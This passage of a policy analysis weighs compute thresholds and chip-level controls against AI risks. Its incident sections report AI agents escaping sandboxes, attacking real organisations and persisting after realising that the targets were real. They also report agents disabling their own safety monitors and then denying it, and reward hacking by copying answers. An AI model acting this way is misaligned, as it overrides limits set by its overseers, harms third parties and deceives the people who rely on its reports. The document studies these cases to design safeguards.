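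Distillation still requires someone to train a teacher model first. A compute threshold can therefore alert regulators when a new ability appears in a large model, but it gives them little control over the models later distilled from it.

### Small models that can already do harm

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looks at models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which can often run on a good home computer. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests and tracked how large a model had to be to reach each score. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

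That figure measures model size, not training compute, so it does not belong in the table of efficiency rates. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests, as Puri acknowledges. But the figure is more relevant to misuse, because a model's size determines what hardware a criminal needs to run it.

Puri then estimated the computing needed for several kinds of attack: disinformation by automated accounts, targeted scam emails, fraud with cloned voices, and deepfakes, including those used for sexual extortion. He took a real case of each and divided it into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a few seconds of speech. He measured the computing each task used on an Nvidia V100, a much older chip than the H100, and ran many simulations with different image sizes, message lengths and models.

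Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates of the compute needed. One automated campaign, around the Brexit referendum, had 50,000 to 100,000 posts. A rough calculation supports the result. Writing 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 30-billion-weight model takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 13 minutes of arithmetic on one modern chip.

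The simulations show that criminals could afford to generate the material, but they don't show that it would fool anyone. Puri relies on other researchers' experiments for evidence of that. In one, models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

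Lowering the thresholds would not solve this problem. Puri also measured the computing needed for five legitimate kinds of work, including predicting protein structures, transcribing phone calls and training recommender systems. Each needed more than any of the attacks, so a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would also stop all five.

Most of these crimes also fall outside the purpose of the American thresholds, which concern disasters that injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Heim and Koessler never proposed using compute thresholds to fight fraud, and they say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model that helps somebody make a pathogen would be more troubling. Puri mentions this danger but did not simulate it. AlphaFold was trained with far less compute than any of the thresholds, and a dangerous biological model could be too.

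### What compute still limits

Defenders of compute controls reply that an attacker with few chips cannot do much at once. This is true of some harms. To have a model with 70 billion weights read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people, a government would need about 400 chips working around the clock. Writing the Brexit posts would take one chip a few minutes. Puri accepts the point for mass surveillance and swarms of drones, but notes that a modest disinformation campaign may influence a major vote and that one successful pathogen design could be catastrophic.

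The argument about scale also supports controls on who can buy or rent large numbers of chips. These controls limit how many copies of a finished model somebody can run, which a training threshold does not, so they are the better tool against mass surveillance.

The stronger argument for thresholds is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, makes this argument on the grounds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, though it acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones. None of the four problems contradicts this, because leading developers can also use better algorithms and more inference, and a distilled model depends on a larger one. A threshold near the frontier can therefore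 give governments a warning, and they can use the efficiency rates to roughly estimate how long they would have before developers with a tenth of the compute caught up.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Ansari's earlier survey of hardware mechanisms cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The EU Act allows updates but has no formula for them. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so it would adjust automatically. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also argues for a moving threshold, as well as clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere has a commercial interest in these rules because it develops models.

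Heim and Koessler say regulators might raise the threshold if the models it covers prove harmless or become too numerous to check. Regulators might also lower it, because better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

These aims conflict. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP kept pace, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. At the slowest rate of decline in Barnett's range, an ability that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the new threshold would be 144 times higher. A rising threshold therefore suits a regulator looking for new dangers, but a known danger needs a falling threshold or a direct test.

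Another drawback of a percentile is that a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered until its competitors had released theirs. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both criteria favour a fixed amount of compute. Changing the figure will take a new law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general use regulations to adjust who was covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

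### Testing abilities and watching use

Capability tests are a closer measure of danger than compute. A tester might check whether a model can break into a practice network or guide a non-expert through making a toxin. Such tests would catch a capable student model that a compute threshold misses. Hooker proposes combining several measures into a risk index.

The main drawback of testing is that it can't begin until the model exists, and by then a thief may already have had a chance to steal the weights. Tests also go out of date, and Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official ones. A regulator would struggle to test thousands of small open models thoroughly, though it could examine the few best ones each year. For large models, it makes sense to use compute before training to decide which developers must prepare, and test results afterwards to decide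 what they must do. California's law already does part of this by requiring large developers to define their own capability thresholds and explain how they will respond.

Governments could also regulate inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run models, including checks on a model's written reasoning. For 15 of the 20, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, although not necessarily in a form good enough for a regulator. A second rater assessed seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent but still a matter of judgement.

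The protection is much weaker against determined opponents. Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate if a well-resourced state runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, though controls that a cloud company applies outside it may survive. The ratings assume that a major commercial provider runs the model, so they do not cover Puri's criminal with a home computer. Monitoring individual questions would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording a training run.

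### Singling out large developers

The state laws' revenue test limits the most expensive duties to companies that can afford them. Officials can check revenue more easily than compute. California also counts affiliated companies' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

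Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A start-up could raise billions from investors and sell almost nothing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10²⁶ training run would take less than a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $400 million. That company would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks or summarise its risk assessments. The state also could not fine it under this law for failing to report an incident.

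The revenue test also cannot extend the law to small models, because a developer must first pass the compute threshold. The California Legislature accepts in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. If Barnett's range is right, lawmakers might have as little as seven months to write that law after a dangerous ability first appears in a covered model.

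## Can chips alone make a model safe?

Compute thresholds, meters and licences are all based on amounts of computing. But a model's safety depends on its outputs and actions, and two models that need exactly the same amount of computing can behave in opposite ways.

### The same arithmetic, different answers

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they are not. In the last step of its calculation, a very small model turns two activations, 3 and 1, into a score for "yes" and a score for "no":

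*yes: (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5*

*no: (3 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7*

The higher score wins, so the model correctly answers "no". Suppose somebody retrains the model to mislead patients, and the retraining swaps the two pairs of weights. "Yes" then scores 7, "no" scores 5, and the patient gets the dangerous answer. Both versions perform four multiplications and two additions. A counter on the chip would record six operations for either version, and each would use up the same amount of a licence's allowance.

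The same is true of full-size models. A 500-token answer takes the same amount of computing whether it explains how to make a vaccine or a weapon. Giving an inspector every weight would not be enough either, because nobody can yet tell from those billions of numbers whether a model is honest.

A mechanism that responds only to how many operations a chip performs, how fast, or where cannot distinguish a harmful use from a harmless one that needs the same operations. The chip could also run a classifier that checks the model's answers, but then the classifier identifies harmful answers and the hardware only proves that the classifier ran.

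Even the text may not show whether a use is harmful. Puri points out that the script for a telephone scam can sound much like the script for an honest sales call. In cybersecurity, commands that are a legitimate exercise on a practice network can be a crime when run against a real company.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in a service that supplied software packages, then used that service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test, and ran code on 41 of its servers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most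 of this.

Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Another considered that the target might be real but persuaded itself that it was not, and a third stopped its attack.

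The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident later in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

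None of these accounts gives stolen weights, smuggled chips or an unauthorised owner as a cause. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, and AISI was testing models as the developers' trusted partner. All three had left out safeguards that protect ordinary customers, to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

### What hardware controls would have changed

Location checks would have changed nothing. The agents did their damage over the network, while the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

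Licences would have done little more, since a regulator would have had no reason to refuse one to a developer testing its own model. Also, if OpenAI's chips had received the 29-day licence from the earlier example on 1 July, it would still have been valid on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

Attestation would have correctly shown that the chips were running the intended software, with the usual safeguards missing. It could have helped only if somebody had already required a safeguard for internal tests. One candidate is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works. OpenAI used this widely but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous,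 because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident.

Requiring every customer safeguard to run would have defeated the purpose of the tests, since testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack anything. A monitor that alerts staff without blocking the model avoids this problem. Attestation could prove that the monitor was running, but in Anthropic's case it would not have detected the open internet connection unless the check included the network settings.

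Someone would have had to order the throttling. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run, so they would hardly have slowed the agents down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

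Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't discover it until late July. Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI has publicly listed happened in May or June and were discovered months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). In one, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June, and OpenAI found out in September.

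AISI reacted much faster. It ended every run within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, which came three days after the unauthorised activity began. An automatic 80% slowdown at the moment of the alert would have reduced the agents' last hour of computing to about 12 minutes' worth, but it would not have affected the previous three days.

Giving the agents less compute might have helped in OpenAI's case. The more reasoning an agent could do on a task, the more likely it was to join the improvised message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A limit on reasoning per task would have made agents give up sooner. Software can easily set that limit, whereas a meter on the chip would count the work of many agents together.

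### Training, testing and refusing

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high score, so the training reinforced cheating. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

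The chips performed that training correctly. A perfect record of the run, with every segment reproducible, would have confirmed that OpenAI followed its plan, including the faulty scoring. To correct the problem, OpenAI is changing what it rewards. Its new scoring programs also assess how a model completed a task and give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

Testing also needs care. Some of AISI's instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI does not think these errors fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. It now plans to check that tasks are solvable, justify each grant of internet access and monitor runs live. More computing power would let AISI run more tests, but someone would still have to notice when a task is impossible.

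Refusing harmful requests also depends mostly on software. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This is the developer's own test of one kind of behaviour, but the improvement did not require different chips.

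### Weights that anyone can download

These safeguards work only while a developer controls the model. The developer loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. OpenAI expects openly available models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

Shutting down such a model would mean finding every copy. An agent can also outlast the model it uses, because it consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses its connection to the first.

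Controlling compute can still limit how many copies of a model someone runs. One server with eight chips can run many agents, but a thousand such servers would need 8,000 chips, which a buyer would struggle to obtain unnoticed. This limit would hinder an attack on thousands of companies at once, but not the small scams and disinformation campaigns that Puri studied.

Compute also limits how far a new holder can improve a model. The short retraining described earlier, which might remove a model's safeguards, would take eight chips about a day and a half. Training the model with a further 10²⁵ FLOP to give it new abilities would take the same eight chips about 99 years. A chip registry or a limit on large clusters could therefore do little about the short retraining but could obstruct the longer training.

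Cloud companies could try to block known dangerous models by comparing the hash of a customer's weights with a list of those models' hashes. The customer could evade this by changing a single weight. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but it would block every researcher who had made a harmless change to an open model. Checking customers' identities and watching for signs of an attack would probably be more useful.

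Controlling compute is much more effective before a model is released. A government that knows where the large training runs are can require tests while the developer still has the only copy. After release, defenders have to do much of the work. Puri gives the example of a model that designs a virus. Somebody still needs a laboratory to make it, so officials could restrict access to the necessary materials. He admits that finding the right points to protect would be hard.

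### Keeping safeguards in place

Supporters of hardware controls can accept all this and still argue that software is not enough on its own. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents interfered with their own monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent switched off alerts to the security team. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not.

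In both cases the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard but treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The difference may not matter much for designing a safeguard, since the monitor stopped working either way.

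Hardware could have made the second case more difficult to carry out. If a server released the model's keys only to approved software, a version without the monitor would have failed the check. The first case is harder to prevent, because the monitoring software could have passed the check with its alerts off unless somebody had included the alert setting in the approved configuration. Developers also change their code constantly, and each change to the protected part would need a new approval from someone other than the agent.

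Hardware safeguards are also useful because they can fail for different reasons from software ones. If an agent can defeat each of three safeguards in one attempt out of ten, and the failures are independent, it defeats all three once in a thousand attempts. But if one administrator's account controls all three, an agent that takes over the account defeats them together. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A control with separate keys, which no account on the cluster could change, would have kept working.

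OpenAI ended the July incident without such a control. Its staff stopped the tests, deleted the accounts the agents had created and later locked away the model's weights. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that a shutdown in one building could be "trivially easy" because somebody could cut the power. A switch in the chip would be worth adding only for situations where cutting the power would be too slow or would stop too much other work.

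Operators cannot depend on persuading a model to stop. Anthropic investigated the AISI incident and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". This was true even when the company told the model that it was dealing with real people, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way, but operators still need a way to stop a model without its agreement.

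### Slowing a model whose intentions are unknown

Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues go further and argue that hardware should limit what a model can do when nobody can tell what it intends. They compare the assumptions behind other safeguards. Training a model to behave assumes that it will comply. Permissions assume that an accountable person starts each program. Export controls and licences assume that the danger comes from an unauthorised user, and a complete shutdown makes sense only if the threat is certain and severe. An authorised agent with unclear intentions fits none of these assumptions, so the researchers would slow it in proportion to the uncertainty and give people time to investigate.

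Nobody can fully verify the intentions of any advanced model, so if uncertainty alone justified throttling, every such model would run slowly all the time. The operator therefore needs evidence that one agent is more suspicious than the rest, and the throttle's design does not provide it. Ma and Forzani note that a detector on the chip would depend on advances in interpretability.

Much depends on the accuracy of that signal. Suppose one in 10,000 agent jobs is about to go badly wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless jobs. Out of a million jobs, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999. It would miss ten dangerous jobs, which would continue at full speed. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged jobs would be dangerous, so operators would not want to cancel every flagged job.

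Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An automatic throttle could slow the agent during those 30 minutes. At the 80% reduction that the Princeton team achieved in simulation, a dangerous agent would do six minutes' worth of computing before the pause. Each of the 9,999 false alarms would lose 24 minutes' worth of computing, or about 4,000 hours in total.

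Pausing flagged jobs immediately would lose about 5,000 hours and stop the dangerous ones completely. A deep throttle would therefore lose only slightly fewer hours than a pause. It makes most sense for work that cannot easily stop and restart, or when the agent may have taken over the software that would pause it. A gentler slowdown would lose fewer hours but give investigators less time.

The signal must also reach the chip. Ma and Forzani require the whole path from detector to throttle to have the same protection as the throttle. An agent that can switch off its monitor, as in OpenAI's October cases, does not need to attack the chip to avoid being slowed. A dead man's switch could slow the chip if the monitor's signed signal stopped, but an ordinary crash would also trigger it. An agent could also hide its reasoning from a monitor that is still running.

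Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that industrial plants already use automatic shutdowns. A refinery can trigger one when its sensors detect hazardous conditions. AI developers have no equally dependable way to measure a model's intentions, so how useful a throttle is will depend on software monitors and the people who respond to them.

### How the work divides

The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. OpenAI could already have stopped its tests in June, but its staff decided not to. The company has since begun to set clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who can stop a run.

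The table shows what hardware, software and institutions can do about each of the main risks. Some of the hardware listed is still experimental.

| Risk | Hardware | Software | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training on smuggled chips | Location checks and compute meters | Analysis of power and network records | Export rules, chip registries and inspections |
| Theft of model weights | Encrypted memory, with keys released only after attestation | Access controls and alerts about unusual transfers | Staff vetting and security audits |
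| A user who wants help with a crime | Proof that an approved classifier is running | Training to refuse, classifiers and account monitoring | Rules on what to refuse, and law enforcement |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions | A way to slow or stop chips if software control fails | Better training, sandboxes and monitoring of written reasoning | Clear authority to stop a run, and incident reporting |
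| An agent that disables its monitor | A check that blocks altered software, or a monitor on a separate processor | Narrow permissions and protected settings | Independent approval of changes to safeguards |
| A dangerous ability that nobody has noticed | Computing power for more tests | Capability tests and interpretability tools | Outside testers and conditions for release |
| Misuse of released weights | Limits on large clusters | Scam detection and faster repair of software flaws | Checks on cloud customers and on access to laboratory materials |

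## Could these mechanisms be defeated or abused, and how soon could they be in place?

A compute meter or a location check is useful only if the chip's reports are true. Smugglers and governments with secret training programmes have the most reason to falsify those reports, and they would have physical access to the chips.

### An owner with a laboratory

Someone who attacks a chip over a network can reach only the functions the server exposes, and the operator may notice the attempt, fix the flaw or cut the connection. An owner faces none of these obstacles and can unplug the chip, study it in a laboratory for months and start again with another if it breaks. The owner also controls the server, the power supply and the network, so the chip's protections have to work without help from anything around them.

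CNAS notes that companies do not typically build commercial security mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Nvidia designed the H100's security features for clouds where several customers share machines, and Ansari quotes a RAND report that says they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial confidential-computing hardware, although Ansari's examples are Intel processors rather than current GPUs.

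Whether a chip is secure enough depends on who wants to break it. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting to look mainly for software flaws. Signed firmware and secure boot, which the H100 already has, can counter most such attacks. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack a few chips. A government with specialised laboratories could take apart almost any chip, but only one at a time. At ten chips a day, a laboratory would need almost eight years to alter the 29,000 chips in the example training run.

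That calculation assumes that every chip needs its own attack. If chips share a secret or a firmware flaw, an attacker has to find it only once. Each chip therefore needs its own key, and the manufacturer needs a way to repair flaws quickly. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering a more serious threat from governments, because a change made during design or manufacture could put the same hidden weakness in an entire production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the defences against this in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that none is sufficient alone, and recommend using several together.

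Better protection also makes the hardware bigger. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design once engineers add defences against physical attack. But even if each block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Design and testing would probably be a greater burden than the extra space. Mistakes in silicon are also permanent, so if cryptographers broke the signature method built into a circuit, the only remedy would be to replace the chip.

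### Evidence of tampering instead of prevention

Ansari argues that governments should not wait for a chip that nobody can tamper with. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites, watches some of them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. These measures raise the chance that others will find out if a country diverts uranium, though they do not physically prevent it.

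The equivalent for AI is a tamper-evident chip or enclosure, which keeps a lasting trace of interference, together with inspectors who look for the trace. Ansari would want breaking the mechanism to cost companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and would want any break by a government to leave evidence. The cost test works only for owners who have the option of obeying, because a government that cannot get a licence at any price will compare the cost of tampering with the value of its project.

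Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly altered 29,000 of them. If inspectors pick 100 at random and can recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

*1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

If the country had altered only ten chips, the chance of detection would be about 0.1%. Tamper-evidence therefore suits meters and licences better than limits on links. A cheater would have to defeat a meter or licence on every chip in a large training run, whereas altering a few chips might be enough to defeat limits on links.

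The evidence may also come too late if a developer finishes training a model between inspections. The threat of discovery deters a government only if it expects other countries to respond.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper-evidence is most useful against a covert cheater, who lets inspectors in because refusing would look suspicious. A smuggler in Shenzhen does not let inspectors in, so evidence of tampering is useless unless somebody seizes the chip. CNAS therefore hopes that later generations of chips will move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

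The designers of FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a second processor, want it to withstand attacks even by governments. If somebody broke in, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip. Ansari reports that the designers expect early versions to compromise on security and say that a high standard of physical security "could take several years". The device also has to avoid false alarms, or ordinary repairs could ruin expensive chips.

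The nuclear comparison has limits, which Ansari acknowledges. Border detectors can pick up radioactive material, but a smuggled chip gives off nothing comparable. Nuclear safeguards also took decades to build and still have gaps. The IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. The comparison therefore supports meters and inspections better than it supports remote off-switches.

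CNAS suggests testing the protections before relying on them in places such as China. The US government would hire people to attack the chips, pay outsiders who report flaws, and offer a public prize for finding weaknesses in AI chips already on sale. Export licences could then depend on how well a chip's security features held up and how risky its destination is.

### The backdoor dispute

A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. TRT World reports that the regulator also asked whether location features could give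 the United States access to secure systems. The regulator may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, but its suspicion was understandable because American lawmakers were openly discussing ways to track and disable exported chips.

Nvidia denied the accusation, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a broader argument against such functions. It calls built-in controls a "gift to hackers" because one flaw could affect every chip that has them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia also points out that hospitals use its GPUs in scanners and air-traffic systems use them in radar.

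This argument is persuasive against off-switches, because an attacker who made the licence check fail could stop chips in many companies at once. It is less persuasive against a function that only signs a number and sends it back, since a flaw there might expose or falsify a location but should not stop the chip. The medical example is also weaker than it looks because CNAS would put the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, although hospitals increasingly rely on data centres too.

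Both sides cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access system in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The Center, which opposes the Chip Security Act, sees this as evidence that even a well-meant government requirement can create a vulnerability.

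The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks are not comparable to the Clipper chip. The Clipper chip used new hardware to give the government access to private messages, whereas a location check uses a timed signal that needs only a software update and cannot read the chip's work. The Fund is right that the two do different things, but location checks could still have flaws despite their narrow function.

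The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that an attacker who broke into the tracking system might learn where sensitive computers are, because American and allied governments use the same chips that companies export. It adds that a flaw could remain in old chips for years after it was fixed in newer ones, and that the extra components would use power and slow the chips down. The H100 prototype needed no extra components, so the last objection applies to more ambitious mechanisms rather than to timed signals. The danger of leaked locations is harder to dismiss, since someone has to store the results of the checks.

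CNAS argues that how a control is designed matters more than whether a chip has one. It contrasts the Clipper chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only genuine system software to run and helps deter theft. These restrictions benefit the device's owner, whereas a location check would not benefit the owner of a smuggled AI chip. The Secure Enclave therefore shows that a secure control is possible, but not that buyers will welcome every such control. CNAS also warns that rushed designs could force a harsh choice between security and usability.

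### Surveillance and concentrated power

Even a perfectly secure off-switch could be abused by whoever controls it. A government that controlled licence renewals could threaten to shut down a trading partner's data centres during an unrelated dispute by refusing to renew their licences. Better security would make this threat more credible, because the partner could not bypass the switch.

Ansari collects several fears from earlier research. An oppressive government could use a chip registry to find and punish people who run computers it dislikes. Large AI companies could influence the licensing rules to keep out competitors, universities and open-source developers. Countries that buy all their chips abroad would depend on the few that make them, above all the United States. Mueller, the most sceptical writer Ansari cites, calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing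 it would require control over distributed computing in general. That objection is weak against a registry of the largest data centres, but it grows stronger as the rules cover smaller groups of chips.

Monitoring also requires information that companies and users would rather keep private. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that CNAS's proposal would require users to report processing data to manufacturers. CNAS describes a more limited system in which the chip's user proves a chosen fact, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the data or code. Ansari still finds a tension, because each way of protecting privacy makes verification somewhat weaker.

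### Who holds the keys

Designers could divide control of a licence system among several governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that all of them, or a majority, should have to approve each operating licence. This stops one government from secretly granting itself permission. But a chip with an expiring licence stops when nobody renews it, so the rule has an awkward side effect. If *m* of *n* governments must sign each renewal, the number that can shut the chips down by refusing is

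*n − m + 1*

If licences need signatures from a majority of six governments, four must sign, so any three can cause a shutdown by refusing. If all six must sign, one refusal is enough. If only two must sign, five would have to refuse, but a thief could forge a licence with just two governments' keys. Designers could instead require several signatures on an order to stop a chip, but a thief could avoid that order by keeping the chip disconnected.

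Ansari rates control by several key-holders as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype for large training runs, and researchers have not settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if one key-holder does not respond.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes publishing the design, which would address a different fear, that the manufacturer or a government has hidden something in it. But an open design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. Inspectors would have to buy chips at random, cut some of them open and compare the circuits with the published plans, and they might still miss a small enough change.

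CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware was up to date. This would prevent owners from keeping an old version with a known flaw, but also from refusing a new version that added a restriction, such as a shorter licence or a ban on certain customers. The manufacturer could therefore widen a narrow control unless somebody else had to agree to changes.

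A law could forbid kill switches outright, but the known drafts of the Chip Security Act do not. According to CSIS, an earlier version would have had the Commerce and Defense Departments study further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper features and throttling, which the government could then have made compulsory within two years. An explicit ban would restrain officials, but a later Congress could repeal it, so leaving the kill-switch circuit out of the chip would be a firmer guarantee.

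### Nvidia's change of position

In August 2025 Nvidia accepted monitoring software if it was optional and the customer controlled it. By December 2025 the company had privately demonstrated location software on those terms. An Nvidia official cited by TRT World said the software would estimate a chip's position partly from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not given a starting date or said exactly how it will verify locations. It has also not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

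Three days later Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). He presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

Nvidia has not accepted kill switches, and its read-only software is much less powerful than the controls it attacked in 2025. The change is in the customer's freedom to decline. Nvidia will also collect the data itself, which gives one company a view of many competitors' data centres.

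Early reactions from customers are mixed. Richard Rudometkin, of the American reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would install the tool if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He is only one reseller, but his answer suggests that some buyers will accept tracking in return for chips.

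### How long development would take

Nvidia could make Fleet Intelligence compulsory quickly because the software already existed. Secure mechanisms inside the chip will take longer. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years, mainly to make the hardware tamper-evident or tamper-proof. Citing the same authors, Ansari adds another four years before enough chips have the mechanisms. The two stages total five and a half to eight years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+".

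A 2019 remark from the Pentagon's research agency makes the lower estimate for development seem optimistic. A programme manager there said that designing a modern chip could take six to nine months, or twice as long if it had to be secure (DARPA, 2019). After those 12 to 18 months of design, the manufacturer would still have to produce and test the chip. DARPA was starting a programme to automate some of the security work, so the extra time may have shrunk since then.

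If chip companies began in January 2027, coverage would become sufficient between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, according to CNAS's figures. Ansari compares such schedules with the period in which a few allied countries still dominate advanced chipmaking and can insist on new features. That period ends around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one, though neither date is a precise forecast. New training methods could also make the mechanisms less useful before then, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents.

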